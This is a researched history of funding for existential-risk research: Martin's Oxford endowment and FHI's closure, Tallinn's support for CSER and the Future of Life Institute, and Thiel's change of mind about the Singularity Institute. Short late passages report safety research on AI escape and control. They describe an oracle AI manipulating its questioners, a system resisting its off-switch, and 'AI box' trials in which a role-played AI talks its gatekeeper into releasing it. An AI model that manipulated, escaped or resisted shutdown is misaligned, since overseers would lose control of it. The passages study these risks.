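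The £3 million a year was income from this capital, equal to 5% of £60 million, and not an additional gift. The Independent reported that the endowment had been invested to provide about that much for research "in perpetuity". CORDIS called it an "indefinite annual endowment of GBP 3 million", which confuses an endowment with the income it produces.

A 5% payout is fairly ambitious for a fund that has to last forever, because the capital must also keep up with inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year and the investments return 7%, the £60 million grows to £64.2 million in the first year. After the school spends £3 million, the remaining £61.2 million buys as much as £60 million did at the start. With the same inflation but a return of only 5%, the fund stays at £60 million and the school can still spend £3 million a year, but after 20 years that sum will buy only what £2 million did at the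 start.

Martin pledged another $50 million in 2009, bringing his total to $150 million. Williamson gives the two gifts as £60 million and £30 million. The first was exceptionally large for a British university. The closest comparison in The Independent was the £75 million that the Wolfson Foundation had given over 40 years.

### Who chose FHI

The James Martin 21st Century School, which became the Oxford Martin School in 2010, mainly funded research elsewhere in the university. An Oxford press officer, Grace Haydon, told Guinnessy that it was "a virtual school in a way", without a central building.

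CORDIS described the school's structure as a hub with changeable spokes. The hub was a director, a few administrators and about ten fellows. The spokes were research institutes, each of which received three years of funding based on a project outline with defined objectives. The only exception was the institute on science and civilisation, which Martin had already paid for and whose job was to connect the others. This structure let the school change its subjects as the century went on, and it meant that an institute could lose its funding while the endowment remained intact.

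Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that Martin planned to fund research on the future. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors.

The dinner conversation that is part of FHI lore may have helped. One former member told Ough that it left Martin "blown away", but Bostrom said there was no single turning point.

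The decision to fund FHI came early. CORDIS did not mention FHI in July 2005 when it gave examples of the school's institutes, which included Susan Greenfield's on the future of the mind and Sarah Harper's on ageing. But Sandberg travelled to Oxford for his job interview that month, so Bostrom must have had the money, or been confident of getting it, within weeks of the launch. FHI had a website by October, a year before The Independent had expected the school's research to begin.

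Neither Ough nor Sandberg names the person or committee that approved Bostrom's proposal. Most likely, Martin chose the broad theme and the university chose the institute, expecting him to like it. Martin could have funded Bostrom directly, as Thiel funded the Singularity Institute, but he paid for a school that could support many people like Bostrom.

Martin stayed involved with the school after endowing it. Sandberg wrote that he took a special interest in FHI's research and argued for the institute whenever he visited Oxford. In 2008 he attended FHI's conference on global catastrophic risk. Ian Goldin, the school's director, said in a tribute after Martin's death that he had been "intimately involved with the School and our many programmes". Tributes tend to be generous, but Sandberg's recollections support Goldin's description.

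### What FHI received from the school

Sandberg's history of FHI has the best figures for its income before 2016. They do not include research grants from public bodies.

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2012 | The school's first grant and its extensions | £1.3 million |
| 2012 to 2014 | The school's programme on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2012 to 2014 | A private donor, as a supplement to that programme | £225,000 |
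| 2013 to 2016 | Amlin, the reinsurer | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | A small number of private individuals | £760,000 |

Sandberg's figure of 60% for the school's share evidently comes from these sums alone. The school's £2.5 million is 60% of the total, about £4.2 million, if the £760,000 includes the £225,000, and 57% if the two are separate.

The first £1.3 million was about £186,000 a year over seven years, or 6% of the £3 million the endowment was supposed to produce. It supported FHI, which in its early years had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in Littlegate House, a plain office block near the centre of Oxford.

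From November 2005 to July 2007 FHI published 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books, according to an institute report that Sandberg cites. Its members had presumably begun some of this work elsewhere. Sandberg admits that they may have done some of it to satisfy grants rather than to answer the institute's own questions. The school's funding was too small and too temporary to free them from that pressure.

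The school increased its support before ending it. In 2011 FHI won a second large grant, worth about £400,000 a year, through a programme on the long-term effects of new technology. The programme's best-known result was an estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that automation might threaten 47% of jobs. Sandberg calls this figure widely cited and misunderstood. Other programmes at the school continued the work.

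This second grant explains why the school has given two dates for the end of its funding. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, a page about its former institute, says "direct funding" ended in 2012. The school's later announcement, *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), gives 2015. The original grant stopped in 2012, while the technology programme's money covered the years to 2014 and probably ran out during 2015.

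### The matching challenge of 2009 and 2010

In March 2009, during the financial crisis, Martin offered the school another $50 million if other donors matched it within a year. People told him he was "nuts", but he and the vice-chancellor disagreed. Martin argued that some foundations and rich individuals still give in bad times if the cause is important enough, according to Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year*.

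The Oxford Martin School counted 30 donors, and Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported more than 30. The donors included the financier George Soros and Adrian Beecroft, formerly of the private equity firm Apax. Together they gave the full $50 million, so the challenge raised a total of $100 million.

The challenge required each Oxford research project to have its own outside donor before it could receive Martin's money, and Newman reported that these donors gave at least $1 million each. The school received more than 35 applications and accepted 19. Thiel's much smaller match was for gifts to the Singularity Institute's general funds.

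None of the 19 was at FHI. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Summer Newsletter 2010* (2010) lists 15 new institutes or programmes, on subjects such as vaccine design, tidal power, solar cells and the future of cities. The other four were new projects at existing institutes, on stem cells, migration, population and the links between biodiversity and disease.

The match increased the number of institutes and programmes in the school from 14 to 29. Ten of the 29 worked on energy and the environment, and seven on health. Only four came under ethics and governance, including FHI, which had been one of the original 14.

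FHI's funding was also small. An equal split of $100 million would have given each project about $5.3 million, or £3.5 million at the exchange rate of the time, which is more than FHI received from the school in its whole history. The actual grants no doubt varied a lot, and some may have had to last much longer than others.

It is unclear whether FHI applied, but the rules were not in its favour. The private donations that Sandberg lists for the years before 2016, excluding the possible extra £225,000, came to £760,000, or about $1.15 million at 2010 rates. An institute that raised this amount in ten years would have struggled to find one donor willing to give $1 million in a single year. Matching let the school support more research without Martin paying for all of it, but it also favoured subjects that already had rich supporters.

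The challenge may have helped FHI indirectly. In 2011, a year after the match, the school awarded FHI the £1.2 million for work on future technology. Money from new donors could have left more of the original endowment's income for existing institutes, but twice as many institutes were now hoping for a share. Sandberg does not connect the grant with the match.

Martin was delighted with the result. "My donation is not charity," he said in a video for the school. He saw it as a way of working on the planet's largest problems, and the challenge did what he wanted, judging by the variety of those problems.

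### Larger donors after the school

Martin died on 24 June 2013. He had a heart attack while swimming off his private island in Bermuda and drowned, according to The New York Times' *James Martin, Technology Consultant and Oxford Benefactor, Dies at 79* (2013). FHI hung his picture in its main meeting room, which was already named after him.

FHI's best-funded years came after Martin's death, beginning with the grants that followed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy then became its most important funder, with a grant of £1.6 million in 2017. In October 2018 Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures announced a gift of up to £13.3 million, then the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history.

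At its maximum, the 2018 gift would have been worth more than five times everything the school had given, but the donors committed only £6 million at the start and set aside the rest for recruiting staff. The grant was to pay for research on AI safety, AI governance and biological threats, a training scheme called the Research Scholars Programme, and up to eight graduate students. FHI grew to about 40 people, ten times its original size.

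The plan depended on hiring, which the institute did not control. Its staff were university employees, and the faculty had to process their appointments. Sandberg wrote that a large part of the grant remained unspent, first because the faculty had too few administrators and later because it froze appointments.

### Closure with money unspent

The freeze began in 2020 and covered hiring and fundraising. The faculty occasionally relaxed it after negotiation, but researchers kept leaving, and by June 2022 FHI's staff had shrunk to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

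In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty. Sandberg called the process a "gradual suffocation". Oxford's public explanation was much vaguer, saying only that the university regularly reviewed "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after such a review. The university also praised the institute's contribution to its field.

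Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason, that it did not have the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this. The two sides therefore more or less agree that administration was scarce. FHI had donors and applicants, but the faculty either could not or would not supply enough administration to employ the applicants.

Accounts differ on the reason for the freezes. FHI's former staff told Ough that they thought the freezes were a deliberate attempt to throttle the institute. Several said relations with the faculty worsened after Chris Timpson became its chair in 2018. Timpson declined to comment, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions by repeating its public statement. The faculty may have had good reasons that it has never explained.

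Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to run FHI, provided some of the strongest evidence against it. He wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail when they should have used university email, and travelled without completing risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty with the monthly bill. These small offences annoyed the administrators on whom FHI relied.

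Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. His resignation letter said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Sandberg is kinder to Bostrom in his history but similarly admits, "We did not invest enough in university politics and sociality". These critics sympathised with FHI's work, so their complaints are hard to dismiss as hostility to the subject.

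A rich donor could not fix the problem, because Oxford, even after accepting a gift, decided whom to employ and how quickly. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more independence, and staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well.

In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email that he had written in 1996, together with an apology, because he had heard that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. According to Bostrom, the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier, but the suspension left FHI without its director for months when the institute was already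 very weak.

Senior staff had considered several solutions: having a chief executive manage the institute while Bostrom led the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university altogether. Some of them suspected that the philosophers had blocked the move to Physics. FHI's AI governance team became an independent organisation in 2021. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on the whole institute in 2019 or 2020.

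### What Oxford gave and what it cost

FHI's staff hesitated to leave Oxford because the university gave their strange subject some respectability. Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked outside academia until Bostrom wrote a paper with him, and Ough regards that paper as the moment when Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom joked that Oxford's gowns and old customs gave cover to eccentrics.

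Besides funding its institutes, the school brought them into contact with researchers in medicine, climate science and economics, whom philosophers might otherwise have had little to do with. Goldin wanted the institutes to influence policy, and the school was willing to pay for them to take their findings to governments abroad.

In return, FHI had to accept Oxford's rules on pay and appointments. Outside academics sat on its hiring panels, and FHI found it almost impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines. Dismissing anyone was also nearly impossible, so Bostrom offered contracts of two or three years and renewed only about 30% of them. Sandberg defends this as a way of taking chances on unusual people, but it meant most researchers could not expect to stay.

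The paperwork was slow even for approved grants. One small donation took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it, and an administrator jokingly named this amount of work "the Oxford". During the COVID-19 pandemic, a donor offered to fund an expansion of a forecasting project led by FHI researcher Jan Kulveit. The expansion never happened because the money would have paid for outside software engineers, which made the grant too difficult for the university to accept.

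The Singularity Institute, by contrast, had plenty of freedom but too little supervision, and it suffered a theft. Oxford's controls would probably have made such a theft much harder, but they also delayed honest spending, which was especially harmful to the Future of Humanity Institute because it wanted to respond quickly to new dangers.

The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied humanity's long-term future, belonged to the same Oxford faculty as FHI and outlasted it. This suggests that FHI's closure was not inevitable. Ough describes the institute as less zany and more "academically legible", meaning that other philosophers could more easily recognise its work as philosophy. Its survival makes it less likely that the faculty simply objected to the subject, although the institute may also have been easier to manage.

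Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the Faculty of Philosophy, which had also housed FHI, for "big-picture thinking" about AI. Martin's school survived, and Toby Ord, one of FHI's first researchers, went on to work there on AI governance.

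## Seed funding: Jaan Tallinn and the Cambridge centre

In 2012 Jaan Tallinn put close to $200,000 (about £125,000 at the time) into the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). James Martin's original gift to Oxford was nearly 500 times as large. Tallinn's money paid for the work of starting the centre, including the slow process of applying for grants. It was too little to keep a research centre running for long, and he did not try to use it that way.

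### From Skype to the Singularity Institute

Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia, where a classmate's father with a government job let a few bright children use mainframe computers. He studied at the University of Tartu, founded a video-game company after Estonia became independent, and in 2003 helped create Skype, for which he developed the backend, the part that users do not see. eBay bought Skype two years later and Tallinn sold his shares, according to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 profile in Popular Science. The magazine calls him a co-founder, but he has described himself as "one of the founding engineers".

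In 2007, while looking for something to do next, Tallinn came across an online essay called "Staring into the Singularity". In it Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that human civilisation would end in less than 30 years, when machines overtook human intelligence. He found that Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 articles and blog posts. Tallinn wrote a program to collect them, sort them by date and format them for his iPhone, then spent most of a year reading them.

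Probably few donors have studied a charity's ideas as thoroughly as Tallinn did before giving it anything. His method had an obvious weakness, because he was relying on the writings of the man he was considering supporting. By the end of his study, he believed that very capable AI could come to dominate people as people dominate apes, or could kill them all.

Tallinn emailed Yudkowsky to offer help, and in about 2009 they met and talked for four hours at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, south of San Francisco. Yudkowsky recalled that Tallinn "actually, genuinely understood the underlying concepts", which he considered very rare. Afterwards Tallinn wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000.

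Tallinn then made larger gifts, including his share of the matching challenge that he and Edwin Evans announced in December 2010. By 2018 he had given the institute more than $600,000 on top of the first cheque, according to Popular Science. The magazine gave no yearly breakdown, so his total by 2014 could be much lower.

Tallinn (2025) recalled that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. He found his collaborators in those two places and later, because of a chance conversation, in Cambridge.

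### Price, Rees and the taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011 Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price, who was about to move to Cambridge. Price asked what Tallinn was working on, and Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds. He also told Price how likely he thought he was to die in an accident involving AI. Price had heard the argument before, but never from someone "with their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business".

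Price was moving to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He already knew Martin Rees, a cosmologist who was then master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society. Rees had been writing about catastrophic risks since *Our Final Century* (2003), and worried most about biotechnology. Price thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between Tallinn and Rees and their circles.

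After Price settled in Cambridge, he introduced them, and the three agreed to set up a centre. He also took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, where colleagues queued to shake his hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with grandchildren who lived far away.

The founders disagreed about how large the risks were. Price had seen no strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi, and Tallinn was not always that pessimistic. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that designer bacteria were the real worry and that the danger from AI seemed far-fetched by comparison. In about 2017 the journalist Richard Sergay asked Price how large the risks from synthetic biology and AI were. Price guessed that each was between zero and 10% this century, and added that he was only a philosopher repeating what better-informed people had told him.

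Price had his own argument for taking AI seriously. Humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, which evolved under tight limits. The brain has to fit through a birth canal, for instance, and run on very little energy. Machines have different limits, so engineers might one day build some that are better than people at controlling the world around them. Humans would then lose the advantage that made them dominant.

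Price argued that what intelligence does matters more than what it is, in reply to critics who doubted that machines could ever be intelligent in the full sense. An automated furniture factory that took over resources people need to live would be dangerous even if it could not write philosophy. He also asked sceptics where they expected AI to stall. If they thought it could match a fish but not an early mammal, they should be able to name something the mammal does that no machine could do.

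These replies make the danger hard to rule out, but they don't show when it might arrive or how likely it is. Price did not need to establish either, because he was arguing only for research. Tallinn compared such precautions to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even when an accident is unlikely. A centre with a broad remit therefore suited all three founders, although Tallinn cared mainly about AI and later called the other risks "gateway drugs".

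### An announcement before a centre

The founders announced their plan in November 2012. The University of Cambridge later treated this as the date of CSER's foundation, but at the time its staff wrote only that the three men had "come together to propose a new centre". The proposed centre had no premises or long-term funding, but it had a growing list of advisers from science, policy, law and computing, and the launch attracted a lot of attention.

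CSER took practical shape over the next nine months. A new interdisciplinary institute at the university, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, agreed to house it and provide logistical support. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy offered to help it reach policymakers and perhaps to run events with it. The advisory board came to include the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers.

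In the summer of 2013, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh became CSER's acting manager, initially for six to twelve months, under the guidance of the three founders. He was a former genomics researcher who was helping to manage FHI in Oxford, and FHI lent CSER part of his time. Tallinn's money covered the hours FHI lost, and FHI used it to hire part-time staff, who took over some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's Oxford duties and also helped with CSER.

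The rest of the seed money paid for a lecture series, workshops, public outreach, and staff time for grant applications and fundraising. Very little of this was research, whereas FHI had used its first grant from the Oxford school to employ researchers.

FHI's staff considered CSER's establishment among their highest priorities, and the two institutes applied for grants together, even though a second British centre could have competed with FHI for scarce money.

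### The European bid

Research councils do not normally pay applicants for the months they spend preparing a bid, so a centre without a grant has nobody to apply for one. Tallinn's money was meant to solve this problem by paying for an organiser who could keep applying after rejections, and for events that brought possible collaborators together in the meantime.

CSER first sought funding from the European Research Council. Soon after the November announcement, Price contacted FHI about a joint application, which they submitted in January 2013 under the title "A New Science of Existential Risk". The lead applicants were Price, Rees, Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist known for his work on sustainability and on what people owe to later generations. If successful, the application would fund CSER's entire first research programme, which would last five years.

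Two months was a short time to plan such a programme, and the applicants submitted the bid well before Ó hÉigeartaigh formally started his part-time job. FHI and the Cambridge professors must have done much of the work on salaries their universities were already paying. Tallinn's money mattered more later, while the applicants waited for an answer and looked for alternatives.

The application passed the first two rounds of assessment. In the summer of 2013, Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to hire a full research team the following spring. The council rejected the application in the final round, although CSER reported that it had been "highly ranked".

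The rejection was a serious setback, but it is weak evidence that the council thought the subject worthless. Assessors had twice let the bid through, and the same council later funded a project at FHI. CSER may have been too new. It asked for five years of funding when it had one part-time manager and had published almost nothing under its own name.

### The next two donors

Two other patrons kept the centre running. Matt Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an organisation in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how their time and money can do the most good. He had helped establish The Life You Can Save, a charity that encourages giving to the world's poorest people. Victoria Elenowitz was managing director of Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies, and had earlier worked with Cambridge's development office.

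CSER described the gifts from Wage and Elenowitz as building on Tallinn's seed funding, and did not announce the sums or any conditions. The gifts paid for another year of workshops, lectures, grant applications, fundraising, network-building and publicity. Tallinn had paid for nearly the same activities, so in effect Wage and Elenowitz provided a second round of seed funding after the first had failed to achieve its main goal.

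The two donors probably came to CSER by different routes. Wage supported the global causes that his own research suggested were most important, and people in his movement had been following CSER since its launch. Elenowitz already had ties to Cambridge. An independent charity could have found a donor like Wage, as the Singularity Institute found Tallinn, but Elenowitz might never have heard of CSER if it had not been part of the university.

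### The first research grants

The breakthrough came when the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the project "Managing Extreme Technological Risks". The grant paid for five postdoctoral researchers, advised by senior Cambridge academics. Their subjects included horizon scanning for new dangers, responsible innovation, and decision theory (the mathematical study of how an agent should choose) as it applies to AI. Bostrom was one of the project's outside advisers.

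The money for researchers seems to have arrived in 2015, judging by employment dates in *Existential Risk*, a case study that the University of Cambridge prepared for a national assessment of research. Ó hÉigeartaigh's Cambridge job began in April 2015, more than two years after the founders announced the centre, and the researcher Shahar Avin started in September. Three more researchers on the list joined between January and June 2016. The case study covers only staff whom the university assessed under philosophy, so CSER may have hired others sooner.

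Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that Templeton's support had been "absolutely central" to CSER's recent success. The interview was for the foundation's own series, where a grantee would be expected to praise it, but he also gave a specific reason. He said the Templeton project served as a core to which CSER could add researchers paid for by other funders. One worked on synthetic biology, another on environmental tipping points and a third on AI policy. He added that traditional funders still found it hard to support such work, because they praised interdisciplinary research more often than they funded it.

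CSER also led to a second institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Price called "a sort of spinoff". Its purpose is wider than CSER's because its staff study how to make the best of AI's benefits as well as how to avoid its dangers.

CSER had grown from one shared employee to about 20 researchers by 2018, when Popular Science profiled Tallinn. By the time of the university's case study, the centre had organised two international conferences and more than 35 workshops for experts.

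A five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust and matching funds from other donors then allowed CSER to plan for 2019 to 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Catherine Rhodes, by then CSER's executive director, wrote in *Fundraising Success* that this marked the centre's shift from a "start-up" to an established part of the university. The donors they thanked included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Tallinn, so he was probably still supporting the centre indirectly, though it now had many other sources of money.

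### Money, a professorship and a reputation

Tallinn gave CSER its first money and also lent it authority. Price was impressed that a successful programmer was warning about the dangers of AI, and hoped other people would be too. Tallinn also knew the small group of people already working on those dangers, most of whom Cambridge's professors did not know.

Price contributed his standing as a professor, which was valuable to a new centre because a professor can apply for large grants, approach heads of other departments as an equal and persuade a university to provide space. He had a permanent salary, so he could spend time on CSER without asking Tallinn to pay him. He described his role as "academic engineering", meaning that he built research communities and left most of the technical work to specialists. By the time Sergay interviewed him, he was CSER's academic director.

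Rees contributed a scientific reputation that very few people in Britain could match. He was a former president of the Royal Society, and his support for a centre on human extinction meant other eminent scientists could join its board without much fear of looking foolish. He had also reached his views independently of Tallinn and was mainly concerned about a different technology, which made CSER harder to dismiss as one rich man's hobby.

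Cambridge was part of the attraction. Price argued that one of the world's oldest scientific universities could give the subject "prominence and academic respectability". The subject also had an earlier link to Cambridge through the mathematician I. J. Good, who trained there and worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. In 1965 Good wrote that an ultra-intelligent machine would be the last invention humans needed to make. He joked that its value might be a "mega-Keynes", a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but warned that he was not sure whether the value would be positive or negative.

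Tallinn's $200,000 would not have covered the Singularity Institute's four main salaries of 2011 for a full year. It could be enough for CSER because the University of Cambridge paid Price, Oxford paid Bostrom, and the host institute provided the logistics. Tallinn had to pay only for events and part of one manager's time.

The same sum would have achieved much less for three unknown people with an equally good idea. They would have had to rent an office, pay themselves and spend years building enough credibility to interest a foundation.

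The European bid failed even though three eminent Cambridge professors and the director of FHI had put their names to it. CSER's founders took very little personal risk, since all of them would have kept their jobs or their fortune if the centre had failed. Ó hÉigeartaigh probably had the most to lose, because he was dividing his time between one institute with temporary funding and another with hardly any.

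### Tallinn's gifts to FHI

Tallinn was also one of the individuals who supported FHI directly. He called it "the most interesting place in the universe" and had given it more than $310,000 by 2018, according to Popular Science. That was more than one and a half times his initial spending on CSER, but spread over a longer period.

Anders Sandberg's history of FHI puts donations from private individuals before 2016 at £760,000. If Tallinn had given all $310,000 by then, his share would be about a quarter, at roughly $1.50 to the pound. It was lower if some of his gifts came in 2016 or later. Either way, he was a significant supporter of FHI, though he gave far less than the Oxford school. His gifts appear to be separate from the payments for Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, which came out of CSER's seed money.

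Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher at FHI, did the kind of work Tallinn wanted to encourage. In a 2012 paper he and Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI kept physically isolated and allowed only to answer questions. Isolation does not make an oracle safe, because the oracle could still manipulate the people who consult it. Armstrong suggested limiting the length of conversations and banning questions whose answers might overturn the existing order.

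Armstrong also proposed giving the oracle simple stand-ins for human survival, such as the number of people crossing a street in Tokyo, and instructing it to keep them steady. This could fail, because a machine could keep a number steady without keeping people safe. He also worked on off-switches, which are difficult because a system pursuing a goal has an incentive to stop anyone from switching it off. None of these ideas solved the problem, but they turned a vague fear into questions that researchers could work on. Armstrong was one of very few people who studied those questions full time.

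### The Future of Life Institute

In March 2014 Tallinn helped found a third organisation, the Future of Life Institute, with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. Volunteers ran it from the Boston area. It was mainly a research and outreach group, free of the university procedures that slowed FHI.

Tallinn co-founded and funded the institute, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026), which summarised *Time* magazine's reasons for honouring him. The article gives no figure for his early gifts. Volunteers did the work, so the institute's first costs were probably small, and his contacts may have helped it as much as his money.

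The University of Cambridge listed the Future of Life Institute in its case study as one of the organisations CSER had influenced, and cited a testimonial from the institute's president. The claim is plausible, but universities write these documents to earn credit for their effect on the world. Tallinn had also co-founded both organisations, so some of the apparent influence may have come from his conversations with his own colleagues rather than from CSER.

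In January 2015 the two organisations held a joint conference where the leaders of AI research teams, including some from Google and DeepMind, met academics from other fields and some policymakers. The organisers kept journalists away so people could speak freely. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that the meeting led to lasting collaborations and to an open letter that thousands of researchers signed. The letter called for more work on making AI beneficial and avoiding its dangers, alongside work on making it more capable.

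Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, gave $10 million that year to the Future of Life Institute, which was then less than two years old. The gift was about 50 times what Tallinn had first spent on CSER. The institute soon began funding others, including researchers at FHI. Tallinn had thus helped create a way for a much richer man's money to reach the field, including FHI, which Tallinn was already supporting.

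### Tallinn's giving in 2025 and 2026

By 2018 Tallinn was supporting 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, in the hope that one of them might work. His stake in the AI company Anthropic has since made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), he reported $51 million in grants for 2024 and more than $4 million for the first three months of 2025. He also pledged at least $10 million to the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in which 12 evaluators recommended grants and he decided how much weight to give each of them. The round grew to an expected $34.92 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which was about 175 times his first outlay on CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the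 evaluators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to which Tallinn had once given $5,000, was due to receive up to $1.607 million, but $1.392 million of this depended on other donors. For 2026 the fund planned to distribute $14 million to $28 million of Tallinn's money in its main round and another $6 million to $12 million for work on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, according to its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

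## Donor intent: Thiel's change of mind and investment in AI companies

Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn supported the Singularity Institute for different reasons. Tallinn hoped to prevent a disaster. Thiel has since said that he was backing a project to speed up technology, and that by about 2015 its members had turned against technology. Both men also bought shares in companies trying to build very capable AI.

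### What donor intent is

Donor intent is what a donor means the money to achieve, whether or not the terms of the gift include it. Outsiders have to infer it from what the donor said and did. Remarks from around the time of the gift are usually better evidence than later memories.

The terms of a gift are the conditions that the donor and charity agree on, and usually only these conditions bind the charity. The charity also has its own mission, and the gift may have effects that neither side foresaw. Suppose a chemist gives a town library £10,000 because she wants more children to become scientists, but her letter says only that the money is for books. The library, whose mission is to serve everyone in the town, spends most of it on detective novels, and the main effect is that pensioners read more of them. The library has respected the terms and pursued its mission, so although the chemist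 may be disappointed, she has no grounds to demand the money back.

As far as is known, Thiel attached no conditions to his gifts about how fast or how safely the institute should work. The institute had not promised him faster progress towards AI, even if he wanted it.

### Thiel's later account

In early 2023 Thiel told the Oxford Union, a student debating society, how his opinion of the institute had changed. *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), a blog post, transcribes his remarks. Thiel recalled that around 2003 people interested in AI were mostly hopeful. They knew that a computer as clever as a person would be dangerous and would take hard work to make friendly, but they expected a good result. As he remembered it, the institute "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology" and wanted to go faster while being "a little bit careful".

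By 2015, Thiel said, its members no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. He compared them to "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp" and said they had gone from transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology, to "something Luddite". He considered his suspicion confirmed in April 2022, when Yudkowsky published a post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests, and should at least try to die with slightly more dignity.

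Thiel went further in September 2025, in a series of closed lectures about the Antichrist. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quoted from recordings that The Washington Post had obtained. Thiel said the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in the 17th or 18th century, but in the 21st he is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer," meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

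By "someone like", Thiel meant a type of person, and he did not say that Yudkowsky was the Antichrist. His underlying worry is political. He has argued in interviews that people frightened of a catastrophe may accept a world government to protect them, and that such a government could hold technology back permanently. He had discussed political theology, and an existential risk that he thought others were overlooking, with the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler (2024). A world government that permanently stopped progress would also be an existential catastrophe by Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, so Thiel's fear is closer to the field's own concerns than his vocabulary suggests.

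Thiel does not think that people like Yudkowsky argue badly. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "the scary, dystopian AI narrative is way more compelling" and that the effective altruists were winning the arguments this time.

### The institute's stated purposes

The Singularity Institute changed the purpose stated on its Form 990 three times while Thiel was supporting it, according to the wording Timelines copied from the forms.

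| Years | Building AI | Making it safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2006 | "Create" a self-improving AI | The AI is to be "Friendly" |
| 2007 to 2009 | "Develop" a self-modifying general AI, and foster a research community | The AI is to be "safe" and "stable" |
| 2010 to 2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of self-improving AI | The AI is to be "safe", and the institute will try to improve humanity's chance of surviving new technology |
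| 2013 to 2015 | Build a smarter-than-human intelligence only "as necessary" | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", through research, publicity and advice |

Thiel is right that the institute began as an attempt to build AI soon. In January 2000, about seven months before founding the charity with the Atkinses, Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity".

Caution played a larger part in the institute's early work than Thiel says. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In April 2001, when the institute began accepting donations, he released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, a long treatment of how to design an AI's goals so that it stays benevolent. He finished it that June, when the institute also published guidelines on the subject.

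In 2002 Yudkowsky ran two "AI box" experiments. In each, he played an AI confined to a computer and tried, by typed conversation alone, to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to let it out. Both gatekeepers did. He repeated the experiment in August 2005 with Carl Shulman, who also let the AI out. Three trials among acquaintances prove little about real machines, but they show that Yudkowsky took the danger seriously.

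Also in 2005, Yudkowsky wrote chapters for Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's book on global catastrophic risks. One described AI in its title as "a positive and negative factor in global risk". The book came out in 2008, so Thiel may not have seen the chapters before his first recorded gift, in December 2005. But the institute also gave presentations on AI and existential risk that year, including at Stanford. A donor who made ordinary enquiries would have come across the warnings. Thiel may have heard them and thought them less important than the ambition.

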